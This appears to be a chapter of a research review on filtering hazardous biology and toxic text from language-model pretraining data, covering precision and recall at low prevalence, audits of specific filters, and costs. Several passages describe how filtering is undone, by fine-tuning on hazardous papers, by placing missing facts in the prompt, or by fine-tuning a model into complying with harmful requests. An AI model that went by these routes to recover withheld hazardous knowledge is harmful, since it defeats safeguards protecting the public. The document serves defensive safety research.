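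Toxicity in the training data can also affect what a model writes. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, quality filtering made a 1.5-billion-parameter model more likely to generate toxic text. Quality and toxicity can go together partly because books scored highly for quality but also contained the most profanity and sexual content. But removing the highest-quality text also made the model more toxic, so the quality score does not fully explain the result. These studies show that a quality filter can concentrate harmful text, but the size of the effect could be quite different for dual-use biology, because weapons knowledge is very different from pornography and insults.

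In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues ran the same hazard filter on two sets of training data. The first was web text from DCLM. The second, used for a short final stage of training, combined more DCLM text with instructions, Wikipedia and many academic papers. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter flagged 0.94% of documents in the first set and 2.02% in the second. The more scientific set therefore had a higher share of flagged documents, although some of the increase may be harmless biology that the filter flagged by mistake. Since the web text had already passed DCLM's quality filter, the comparison does not show how that filter changed the share of hazardous pages.

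Developers could measure this by running a hazard filter on a large random sample of pages taken before quality filtering, having experts check the flagged pages, and then scoring all the pages with each quality classifier. H would be the share of confirmed hazardous pages that pass, and K the share of all pages that pass. Hazardous pages that the filter misses could bias the result, so the experts should also check some pages that scored just below its threshold.

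If H/K is high, running the hazard filter first will not help by itself. When both filters use fixed thresholds, the same pages survive in either order, and starting with the filter that needs less computation per page only reduces the total computation. The order does matter if developers set the hazard threshold as a percentile, for example by always removing the 1% of pages with the highest hazard scores. After a quality filter has increased the share of biology, harmless biology pages may fill more of that 1%, leaving hazardous pages with slightly lower scores in the corpus.

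## Why rare targets change the arithmetic

Even a good hazard filter may flag pages in a random sample of the web that experts find are nearly all harmless. The same error rates could be acceptable in a quality filter such as FineWeb-Edu's, because about 9% of random web pages meet its standard, whereas pages that would give real help with a weapon are presumably far rarer.

### From error rates to precision

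Suppose a corpus has N documents and a prevalence of p, and a classifier has recall r and false positive rate f. The corpus contains pN target documents, of which the classifier flags rpN. It also contains (1 − p)N other documents, of which the classifier flags f(1 − p)N. Precision is the share of all these flags that are correct, and N cancels out:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

At a prevalence of 10%, a classifier with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, an illustrative figure, its precision falls to about 0.2%. In a corpus of a billion documents, the counts would be as follows:

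| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless documents | 49,995,000 | 949,905,000 | 999,900,000 |
| Total | 50,090,000 | 949,910,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The filter finds 95,000 hazardous documents and misses 5,000, but it also flags about 50 million harmless ones. If a reviewer spent one minute on each flagged document, checking them all would take more than 400 years of full-time work.

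The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × p / (1 − p)

A flag multiplies the odds that a document is hazardous by r/f, which is 19 here. If the odds start at 1 to 9, they become 19 to 9, and most flags are correct. If they start at 1 to 9,999, they become 19 to 9,999. To make half the flags correct at that prevalence, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.0095%, roughly 500 times lower than the rate used here.

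Raising recall from 95% to 100% would leave precision at 0.2%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% would raise precision to 1.9%. Developers can also run a first stage that uses little compute and discards most harmless documents, so that hazardous documents make up a larger share of the pool the classifier works on.

### How rare hazardous text is

Most published measurements cover broader categories of text than weapons instructions. *Towards Safer Pretraining* used GPT-4o to label three million web pages. It classed 4.1% of Common Crawl pages as toxic, compared with 3.9% of FineWeb pages and 2.1% of pages from C4, an older filtered corpus. Toxic pages about illegal activities, such as guides to fraud, made up 0.7% to 0.9%.

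*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) searched 410 million documents for technical terms linked to biological threats and found that 8.42% contained enough of them to need a closer look. Llama 3.3 70B then labelled about 75,000 of these and marked 11% as containing knowledge the researchers wanted to remove. If that sample was representative, about 1% of all the documents contained such knowledge, not counting any that the search missed. But the target was knowledge related to WMDP's questions, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that is much broader than working instructions.

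Even a whole subject can make up less than 1% of web text. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) found that astronomy made up 0.53% of a stream of web text, the programming language Rust 0.22% and Chinese 0.15%. Detailed help with making a weapon is a tiny part of a few scientific subjects, so its share is plausibly well below 0.1%. Whether it is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million is still a guess.

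Measuring a very low prevalence is hard because the labeller makes mistakes too. A labeller with recall r and false positive rate f will label this share of documents as hazardous:

apparent prevalence = rp + f(1 − p)

Suppose the labeller has 95% recall and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless documents. If the true prevalence is 4%, the apparent prevalence is 3.9%, which is close enough. At a true prevalence of 1 in 10,000, it is 0.11%, eleven times too high. Measuring the prevalence of a rare hazard therefore requires checking the labelled documents again, preferably with experts.

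### Too few examples to learn from

Rarity also leaves few examples for training and testing the classifier. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 460,000 pages, like FineWeb-Edu's, would contain only about 46 hazardous ones. If developers set aside 50,000 pages for testing, as Penedo and colleagues did, about 41 hazardous pages would remain for training and five would be in the test set. Five pages are too few to distinguish a recall of 95% from one of 80%.

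The annotator model's false positives would far outnumber these few examples. With the same error rates as the labeller above, it would correctly label about 44 pages as hazardous and wrongly label about 460 others as hazardous. Over 90% of the "hazardous" training examples would be harmless, and the corpus classifier would mostly learn to recognise the kinds of harmless pages that the annotator mislabels.

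A larger sample solves only the first problem. To collect 10,000 hazardous pages, the annotator would have to label 100 million. At the speed of Essential AI's labelling model, this would take about 20,000 GPU-hours, which a large developer could afford. But the number of wrong labels would grow in proportion, to about 100,000.

Developers therefore usually look for positive examples elsewhere. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for a small language model called SafeLM that rates web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). To get enough unsafe examples, they added 9,000 toxic texts, a third of them from the forum 4chan, to 30,000 random pages from FineWeb. When training the larger versions of the classifier, they also weighted mistakes on unsafe pages 100 times as heavily as mistakes on safe ones to favour recall, and accepted a lower F1 score.

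Both methods change what a score means. As with quality scores, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of the two classes gives a document with likelihood ratio R a score of R / (R + 1). To get the real odds that the document is a target, developers have to multiply R by the odds of a target in the corpus. The next table shows the results for a prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

| Score | Likelihood ratio | Real chance that the document is hazardous |
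|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 50% |

A document that scores 0.5 is therefore no more likely to be hazardous than one picked at random. The ranking is still correct, so developers can compensate with a much higher threshold. Extra weight on unsafe examples has a similar effect. If mistakes on them count 100 times as much, an ideal two-class classifier gives a score of about 0.5 to a page with a 1% chance of being unsafe.

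### Recall is much harder to measure than precision

If hazardous documents are very rare, developers can estimate a hazard filter's false positive rate without labelling anything. Nearly every document in a random sample is harmless, so the share that the filter flags is almost exactly its false positive rate. Estimating precision does require labels, but labelling a few hundred flagged documents is enough for a rough estimate.

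Measuring recall means finding documents the filter missed. In the example of a billion documents, 5,000 misses lie among 950 million unflagged documents, so reviewers would have to read about 190,000 to find one miss. Finding 30, enough for a rough estimate, would mean reading about 5.7 million.

A small check that finds no misses is weak evidence that a filter works. If reviewers read n random unflagged documents and find no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3/n of all unflagged documents are harmful. If they read 10,000 and all are harmless, the corpus could still contain 285,000 missed documents, and the filter's recall would then be 25% instead of 95%.

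Reviewers can reduce the work by reading more of the documents that scored just below the threshold. Suppose half of the 5,000 misses are in the top-scoring 1% of unflagged documents. About one in 3,800 documents there would be a miss, which is 50 times the rate among all unflagged documents. The other half would be spread over 940 million documents, at about one in 376,000. Developers can't ignore these low-scoring misses, because they may include kinds of text the classifier has never learned to recognise.

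*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters for hateful and sexual text, narrowed the search differently. It ran other safety models on 257,210 sentences that four filters had let through, all from documents in which at least one filter had flagged another sentence. Such a sample is likely to contain more misses than random text, but it cannot show how many misses there are in documents that no filter flagged.

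Developers can also plant known hazardous documents in the corpus and count how many the filter finds. This measures recall only for the kinds of document they thought to plant. They can also run a second detector that works differently from the filter. If it finds 1,000 documents that experts confirm as hazardous, and the filter had already flagged 950 of them, the filter's recall is about 95%. This takes far less reading than a random search, but the estimate will be too high if the filter and the second detector tend to miss the same documents.

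For a few subjects, an independent marker makes recall easy to measure. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* used astronomical vocabulary, syntax found only in Rust, and Chinese characters to label documents, then tried to remove those documents with a simple word-based classifier. Changing the threshold alone could reduce the remaining share to 10% for astronomy, 3% for Rust and 1% for Chinese, but no lower. Removing more required deleting documents directly by their labels. Dangerous biology has no comparably distinctive marker, so developers of a hazard filter can't measure what remains as easily or delete it this way.

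### Why a high F1 score can be misleading

Many published tests contain a far larger share of hazardous documents than a random sample would, often about half. The next table shows how the classifier with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate performs as its target becomes rarer.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 score | Wrong flags per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.79 | 0.5 |
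| 1% | 16% | 0.28 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.04 | 53 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.004 | 526 |

The classifier separates the two classes equally well in every row. A filter with an F1 score of 0.95 on a balanced test set can therefore still flag more than 500 documents wrongly for every one it flags correctly when the target is rare enough.

Anthropic's experiments in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* show a related problem. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) had no labelled documents about CBRN weapons, so they generated a test set with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The harmful documents answered WMDP questions, and the harmless ones answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94. If the two classes were equally common, a score of 0.94 could mean 94% recall with a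 6% false positive rate, which would be slightly worse than the classifier in the table.

The ranking did not hold up on real data either. When the researchers added the higher-scoring classifier as a second step after the smaller one, the combined filter did worse than the smaller one alone. The model trained on the filtered text even did slightly better on dangerous questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic test documents. They also read samples of the flagged documents, which matched what they wanted to remove. This is encouraging evidence of precision, but it does not measure recall.

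Correcting a test score for prevalence is not enough if the harmless test documents are unusual, because a filter's false positive rate depends on the mix of harmless documents. For example, the keyword search in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 58% on a test set made from scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and the published counts imply a false positive rate of about 53%. When O'Brien and colleagues added web pages to the test, precision fell to 44% and the false positive rate rose to about 69%.

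The added pages all came from documents the search had already flagged, so it was bound to flag the harmless ones again. On the full corpus, it flagged only 8.42% of documents, so its false positive rate there cannot be much above 8%. Yet its precision was only about 11%, according to Llama's labels, because the target was much rarer than in the tests. No one could have predicted this from either test set. Recall was 98% on both, but the hazardous test documents closely resembled the papers that had supplied the keywords, and recall on the full corpus is unknown.

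### Cutting a fixed percentage

A fixed percentage suits a quality filter but is arbitrary for a hazard filter. A group of Swiss institutions nevertheless used one to remove toxic text from the training data for its open models, as *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes. The developers trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest scores. The labelled texts had ratings for five kinds of toxicity, such as religious bias and violence. Toxic examples were scarce, so the developers counted any text whose ratings totalled more than zero as toxic. They then discarded enough harmless examples to make the two classes equal in size, and chose the version of each classifier that was most accurate on a similarly balanced set.

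If a filter removes a share c of all documents and the prevalence is p, then even a perfect ranking has limits:

- Precision cannot exceed p/c.
- Recall cannot exceed c/p.

Suppose 1% of the documents in one language are toxic, and 8% in another. Cutting 5% of the documents in each language removes at least four harmless documents for every toxic one in the first, and leaves at least three-eighths of the toxic documents in the second. If a hazard appears in 1 in 10,000 documents, the precision of a 5% cut is at most 0.2%.

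For toxicity in English, 5% may be about right. *Towards Safer Pretraining*, which defines toxicity differently, classed 3.9% of FineWeb's pages as toxic, so a perfect ranking could have a precision of up to 78%. There is no reason to expect the same share in Polish or Chinese. A fixed share does avoid the problem that scores from nine separately trained classifiers may not be comparable. Developers could also solve this by having people read documents at various scores in each language and setting the threshold where toxic ones become rare.

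Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not apply the cut to code, mathematics, FineWeb-Edu or an educational selection from DCLM, because they considered these sources already filtered. That assumption is risky because the older quality filters that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested let most harmful sentences through, though FineWeb-Edu's filter works differently and may do better.

The choice of cutoff also affects later models. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued training the first Apertus models on more data, so the new models still contain whatever the old ones learned from text that passed the cutoff.

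A hazard's share of the corpus may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a tool for searching Apertus's training data and reports how many times the name of each of several dangerous chemical agents occurs there. It gives counts instead of prevalence because earlier research suggests that what a model learns depends on the number of occurrences. If so, doubling the corpus with harmless text would halve a hazard's prevalence without making the model safer.

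### What an audit of the SafeLM classifier found

The classifier released with SafeLM gives a rare example of what happens to precision on a real corpus. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) used it to find harmful documents in a large sample of Olmo 3's training data, then had Claude Opus 4.6 re-rate some of the flagged documents. After removing duplicates, the classifier's scores were as follows:

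| Score | Meaning | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | 77.4% |
| 1 | Minimal | 9.7% |
| 2 | Mild | 8.2% |
| 3 | Moderate | 2.7% |
| 4 | Significant | 1.0% |
| 5 | Severe | 1.0% |

Minder and colleagues treated documents that scored 3 or more as harmful, and these made up 4.7% of the total. Of 975 documents that the classifier rated severe, Claude agreed on only 2.7%, or about 26. It rated 61% of the 975 as 0 or 1, which the researchers count as benign. The documents that the classifier typically misrated were website ownership records, lists of keywords about pirated files, search-engine spam, chemical safety data sheets and source code.

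The middle scores were too high as well. Claude gave a lower score to 85% of the documents that the classifier had rated 3 and to 98% of those it had rated 4. These figures imply that, by Claude's ratings, at least 60% of the documents above the threshold did not belong there. The opposite mistake was rare. Of 1,000 documents that the classifier had rated 3 or 4, Claude rated only three as severe.

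These results put severe documents at a little under 0.04% of the corpus, or about one in 2,600. Those that the classifier rated 5 and Claude confirmed make up about 0.027% of the corpus, and the severe ones it rated 3 or 4 add about 0.011%. The total is a minimum because the audit excluded documents scored below 3. It also covers severe harm of every kind, so text about CBRN weapons must be only part of it.

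Minder and colleagues say that the audit did not measure how many harmful documents scored below the threshold. This omission matters because 95.3% of the documents scored below it. If just one in 2,000 of those were severe, the classifier would have missed more severe documents than it found. We therefore can't tell from the audit whether the classifier's recall is excellent or poor.

Rarity probably explains only part of the low precision. The classifier's training gave extra weight to unsafe examples, which raises its scores. It was also trained on web pages and toxic comments, so source code and website records may have been unlike its training data. For their own corpus, Maini and colleagues combined a similar classifier with a language model's ratings and kept the higher score, so the audit does not measure the precision of their full method.

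Claude's ratings may also be wrong. Maini and colleagues found that language models can badly misjudge harmless pages. One Llama model gave an article about motorised sunglasses a 4 because it mentioned the sun's radiation, and a small Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets a 3 for "illegal activity". Claude Opus 4.6 is much more capable than either model, but it could still be too lenient or too strict.

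Some of the disagreement may also come from the rubric. In Maini and colleagues' version, publishing personal information without consent is enough for a score of 5, and website ownership records often contain names and addresses. The classifier may have applied the rubric more literally than Claude did.

*No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, had the same problem with its training images, because a collection is "0% unsafe" only according to the labeller used to build it. The researchers rebuilt the collection using stricter and different definitions of "safe" to check whether their conclusions depended on the labeller. A text audit could run a similar check with a second model and a sample of human ratings.

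Even so, Claude's rating errors are unlikely to explain the main finding. For half of the 975 documents to be severe, Claude would have had to underrate about 95% of the severe ones. The exact number of severe documents is much less certain. If Claude wrongly rated just 2% of the non-severe documents as severe, those errors would account for about 19 of the 26 it confirmed.

### When low precision does little harm

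A developer may reasonably accept low precision if the filter removes only a small part of the corpus. The filter in the worked example removes 5% of a billion documents, whereas the FineWeb-Edu filter discards about 90% of its text and improves the model. If the wrongly flagged documents were a random 5% of the web, losing them would hardly matter.

*Deep Ignorance* offers some support for this view. Its strictest filter removed every document the keyword search flagged, about 31 million of which were harmless, judging by Llama's labels. The model trained on the rest averaged 55.5% on four general tests, compared with 56.1% for a model trained on everything. MMLU fell from 44.9% to 43.2%. These losses are small, but only MMLU covers biology, and it mixes biology with dozens of other subjects.

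However, wrong flags are rarely random. Suppose 1% of a billion pages are about biology, and a filter wrongly flags 5 million pages while finding 95,000 hazardous ones. Its precision is 1.9% whichever pages it wrongly flags. But those wrong flags remove 0.5% of the biology pages from the training data if they are spread evenly over the corpus, and half if they are all on biology pages.

Real hazard filters tend towards the second case, because harmless pages about a dangerous subject are the easiest to confuse with dangerous ones. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* included "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", ordinary terms in biology and medicine. In the SafeLM audit, safety data sheets, which explain how to handle chemicals safely, were a common false positive. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, most of the classifier's false positives were pages that only reported harmful incidents.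 Pages that discussed harmful subjects without being harmful made up 10.6% of FineWeb, nearly three times the share of toxic pages, so a filter that confuses the two could remove a lot of harmless text.

Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments with CBRN filters. The main drawback of filtering too aggressively was lower performance on chemistry and biology, but at the threshold they chose, the filter reduced dangerous knowledge with no significant loss in either subject. The damage to neighbouring science therefore depends on how aggressively a developer filters. A developer can look for this damage by recording what share of the pages on virology, toxicology or vaccines the filter removes, because the share removed from the whole corpus is too coarse a measure.

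How much a wrong flag matters also depends on what the developer does with the document. In their main training runs, Minder and colleagues kept flagged documents and inserted a short comment on the text's values into each one. A mistake only added an unnecessary comment to a harmless page, so they deliberately chose a low threshold. Each mistake matters much more if the developer deletes flagged documents.

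Average precision can also make a low threshold look better than it is. In the SafeLM audit, about one in 37 documents with a score of 5 was severe, compared with about one in 333 of those with a score of 3 or 4. A developer who cared only about severe text and lowered the threshold from 5 to 3 would find about 40% more of it but flag nearly five times as many documents. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the extra documents are and how useful the harmless ones would have been, which average precision does not measure.

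## Building a hazard filter in stages

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* has two stages, a crude search that rules out most of the harmless documents and a better classifier that examines the rest. It is the most openly documented hazard filter so far. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, released the code and the trained models but withheld the flagged documents and parts of the prompts.

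They could be this open because their target was not weapons instructions but the stand-in knowledge covered by WMDP's biology questions (WMDP-Bio).

### Finding enough examples

The positive examples began with 24,453 research papers that experts had selected for WMDP, including papers they had used to write its questions. About 20,000 of these went into the filter's training, validation and test sets. O'Brien and colleagues kept every rewritten version of a paper in the same set as the original, because otherwise the test would partly have measured whether the classifier recognised papers it had already seen.

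Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 75,000 web pages, drawn from those the crude search had already caught rather than from a random sample. It marked about 8,500 of them as targets. Its labels suggest that targets make up about 1% of the whole corpus, so a random sample of the same size would have yielded only about 700.

The training set for the second stage was as follows:

| Source | Target documents | Harmless documents |
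|---|---|---|
| Research papers and other reference texts | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewritten papers | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

The researchers told Llama to mark borderline pages as targets and to lean towards marking technical text about COVID-19 as a target too. The labels therefore favour recall, and the true share of target pages may be below 1%.

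Sampling from the first stage also has the advantage that the classifier trains on pages like those it will later classify. The drawback is that the term search misses web pages that discuss the subject in words not on its list, so those pages never reach the second stage, either in training or in use.

### The first stage: a list of terms

The researchers built the list in three steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B read each of the 15,231 target papers in the training set and extracted scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary text.
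2. Llama then judged whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk.
3. The researchers kept a term only if target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the biology papers.

This left 6,178 terms, many of them names of viruses, genes, immune cells, and laboratory materials and methods. Documents with two or more of these terms go on to the second stage, and the rest stay in the training data without further review. The search is simple text matching, so it needs no GPU.

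The next table uses the earlier example of a billion documents, 1 in 10,000 of them hazardous. The first-stage figures come from the list, with 8.42% of web documents escalated and 98% recall on the test sets. The second stage is assumed to be the same classifier as before, with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

| Stage | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents | Hazardous share |
|---|---|---|---|
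| Whole corpus | 100,000 | 999,900,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Escalated by the list | 98,000 | 84,102,000 | 1 in 860 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 93,100 | 4,205,100 | 1 in 46 |

The list cuts this classifier's wrong flags from about 50 million to 4.2 million. But overall recall falls from 95% to 98% × 95%, or about 93%, because both the list and the classifier now have to catch a hazardous document.

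Both assumptions are generous. The harmless documents that reach the second stage are the ones most like the target, so a classifier will probably flag more than 5% of them. The list's recall on the web is unknown and may be well below 98%. If it were 80%, the hazardous share after the first stage would hardly change (1 in 1,050), but the list would miss 20,000 hazardous documents instead of 2,000, which no improvement to the second stage could recover.

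### Why the list's test precision says little about the web

The list's precision was 44% on the test set that included web pages, but only about 11% on the web corpus. The next table separates the effects of the two differences that matter, the share of targets and how hard the harmless documents are to classify.

| Documents | Share that are targets | Share of harmless documents flagged | Precision |
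|---|---|---|---|
| Test set of papers and rewritten papers | 43% | 53% | 58% |
| The same test set with web pages added | 36% | 69% | 44% |
| Web corpus, going by Llama's labels | About 1% | About 7.5% | About 11% |
| Web corpus, if 1 in 10,000 is hazardous | 0.01% | 8.4% | 0.12% |

The test set has a high share of targets, which raises precision, but its harmless documents are unusually hard to classify, which lowers it. These effects partly cancel. With everything else unchanged, precision would drop from 44% to about 1.4% if the share of targets fell to 1%, or rise to about 88% if the harmless documents were as easy to classify as those on the web.

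### The second stage: a classifier with a very low threshold

The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, a small transformer that O'Brien and colleagues trained on the documents above. It did better than two older models of this kind, probably because it can read up to 8,192 tokens at once. The researchers split longer documents into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above the threshold. This can catch hazardous passages that a filter might miss if it read only the start of a file or averaged over all of it.

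The threshold was 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training set had about two harmless documents for every target, so an ideal classifier would give this score to text nearly 50 times as typical of the harmless examples as of the targets. A document therefore had to look very clearly harmless to pass. Real classifiers rarely give such exact probabilities, but the low threshold was plainly meant to favour recall.

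The researchers chose this number because it removed about 5% of the data for the final stage of training, a smaller mix with a much higher share of scientific papers than the web. The list had escalated 9.36% of that mix, and the classifier flagged 4.96%, so it removed just over half of what it examined. A classifier that removes half of its input can at best double the share of hazardous documents, from what it examines to what it flags. In the worked example, the share would rise from 1 in 860 to 1 in 455, even if the classifier caught every hazardous document. The second stage in *Deep Ignorance* therefore mostly kept harmless text that the list had escalated, and did little to make the flags more reliable.

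The paper prints twelve randomly chosen documents that both stages flagged, two from each of six sources. Some, such as a study of hepatitis B patients, are at least from a relevant field. The others include a news article on oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia entry on a basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a programmer's question about protecting software from copying, and French translation exercises. Twelve documents are too few to estimate an error rate, but O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the false positive rate is probably high. They suspect that the classifier wrongly flagged the translations because it was trained only on English. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists the many languages of internet text among the main difficulties of filtering.

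A higher threshold would have kept much of this text. At a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of the web documents, about the share expected from Llama's labels. O'Brien and colleagues trained and released a model on this more lightly filtered data but left it out of their main tests. Those tests therefore show that removing 5% to 9% of the documents works, but not how much of that removal was necessary.

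### What the filter cost

Building the filter and running both stages on all the data took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training one 6.9-billion-parameter model. Rewriting papers used about half of these operations, and running ModernBERT used less than a third.

The filter's overhead looks larger when measured in GPU time. The filtering run used 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours, while training a model took about 15,600. Filtering evidently used its GPUs far less efficiently than training did, which better engineering could fix. A developer also needs to filter a corpus only once, no matter how many models it trains on the result.

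Fewer than 10% of the documents matched the list and went on to ModernBERT. If those documents were of average length, running the classifier on everything would have taken about 3% of the training computation. For a model ten times as large trained on the same data, it would take about 0.3%. A developer at that scale could skip the list, which misses hazardous text that doesn't contain its terms, but the classifier would then need a far lower false positive rate.

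### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of the more scientific mix. They compared an unfiltered model mainly with two others:

- The strong filter used the list alone throughout and removed every document with two or more terms.
- The weak filter also used the list alone on the web text, but used both stages on the final mix. Documents that the list had caught and the classifier had cleared took the place of those removed, which kept the amount of science similar.

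WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing should score 25%. But always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three larger models that saw only the options, without the question, scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers therefore removed the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly this way, which left 868. They also tested the models on 1,076 questions without showing the options, by measuring which of the four answers each model assigned the highest probability.

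| Model | WMDP-Bio, all questions | Questions not guessable from the options | Options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 43% | 36% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 40% | 35% | 24% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 41% | 34% | 27% | 57.9% |

The first column is nearly useless as a measure of knowledge, because the unfiltered model scored no higher with the questions than the larger models did without them. Filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance on the harder set, and nearly all of its margin on the test with hidden options. O'Brien and colleagues describe the best result as near random chance, which is true of the test with hidden options but not of the multiple-choice test. The remaining margin on the multiple-choice test may come from knowledge the filter missed, or from cues in the options that the three larger models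 did not all pick up.

The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models probably didn't arise because the filtered ones had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. When the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 examples in that format, both gained about two points on the harder questions, and the gap between them stayed the same.

The weak filter's higher general score is probably not a real benefit. The gain comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, where the score rose from 47% to 54%. The other three tests averaged 59.0% for the unfiltered model and 59.2% for the filtered one. Practice on multiple-choice questions also raised LAMBADA scores by 8 to 10 points, so filtering is not the only thing that affects them.

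All these models are weak by current standards. The researchers stopped once the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, whereas Llama 3.1 8B scores 72%. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

### How long the ignorance lasts

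Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the material they had missed. They fine-tuned each model on the WMDP papers for two passes, totalling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still performed worse than the unfiltered model had before this fine-tuning.

For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal processing. Before any tampering, it suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did. But a little fine-tuning on the same papers brought the knowledge back, and so did fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia did not bring it back, as one would expect if they had never learned it.

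Ten thousand steps is only a modest obstacle, because an attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run many more. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training text would be harder. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material could require rarer expertise. This argument depends on how much text an attacker needs, which they did not measure.

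Later experiments suggest that very little text can be enough to undo filtering. In *DETER* (2026), researchers removed medical text from the training data of models with up to about a billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model did, about 3,000 times less text than O'Brien and colleagues used. However, predicting medical prose is easier to learn than answering expert questions, and *DETER* cautions that its results may not extend to hazardous knowledge or larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also finds that relatively little retraining can reverse filtering in models of protein sequences. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), which re-tested two of the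 *Deep Ignorance* models, argues that a model that lacks information will not necessarily resist tampering.

An attacker may be able to get around filtering by putting the missing information in the prompt, without retraining the model. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the summaries of WMDP papers, then asked each one with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summary, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them, so a filtered model that can search the web may be able to look up what it lacks. Circuit breaking blocked this use of the prompt, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the summary.

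How serious this is depends on the setting. A person who can find the right paper has already done part of the work, so the model adds less. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from this, by training a model without dual-use biology and connecting it to a library of such papers only for trusted researchers.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from the SafeLM project, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered for toxicity and other harms. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. Their explanation is that a model needs particular facts to describe a laboratory technique, and few documents contain them, whereas it can be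 abusive or compliant without rare knowledge.

### What developers disclose

Commercial developers have published far less about their hazard filters. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a paper on removing single tokens instead of whole documents, most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. It is harder to find out what they filter and how well it works.

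In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI released the weights of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, with an unusually clear account of how it had filtered the training data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company filtered its 23.8 trillion training tokens for personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, but left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training runs. It therefore appears to have used no filter aimed specifically at weapons knowledge.

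The same report gives results from a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons. Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models, while 31% is enough to beat the median expert. The lead means little, because the top five models were within a point of each other and even the lowest scored 48%. Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because the company judges each model by what it adds to the open models already available. By that standard, a developer has little reason to filter as long as its competitors do not.

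One of the other 12 models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, did have a hazard filter. OpenAI reused a CBRN filter to remove pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to company documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Yet the model must have scored at least 48% on the pathogen test, well above the expert median. This does not prove that the filter failed, because no one outside OpenAI can test an unfiltered version, and the questions may cover knowledge that the filter was meant to leave in. But Casper and colleagues cite an earlier study that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They suggest that success depends on details of the filter, but found comparisons difficult because developers often don't document how much data they removed.

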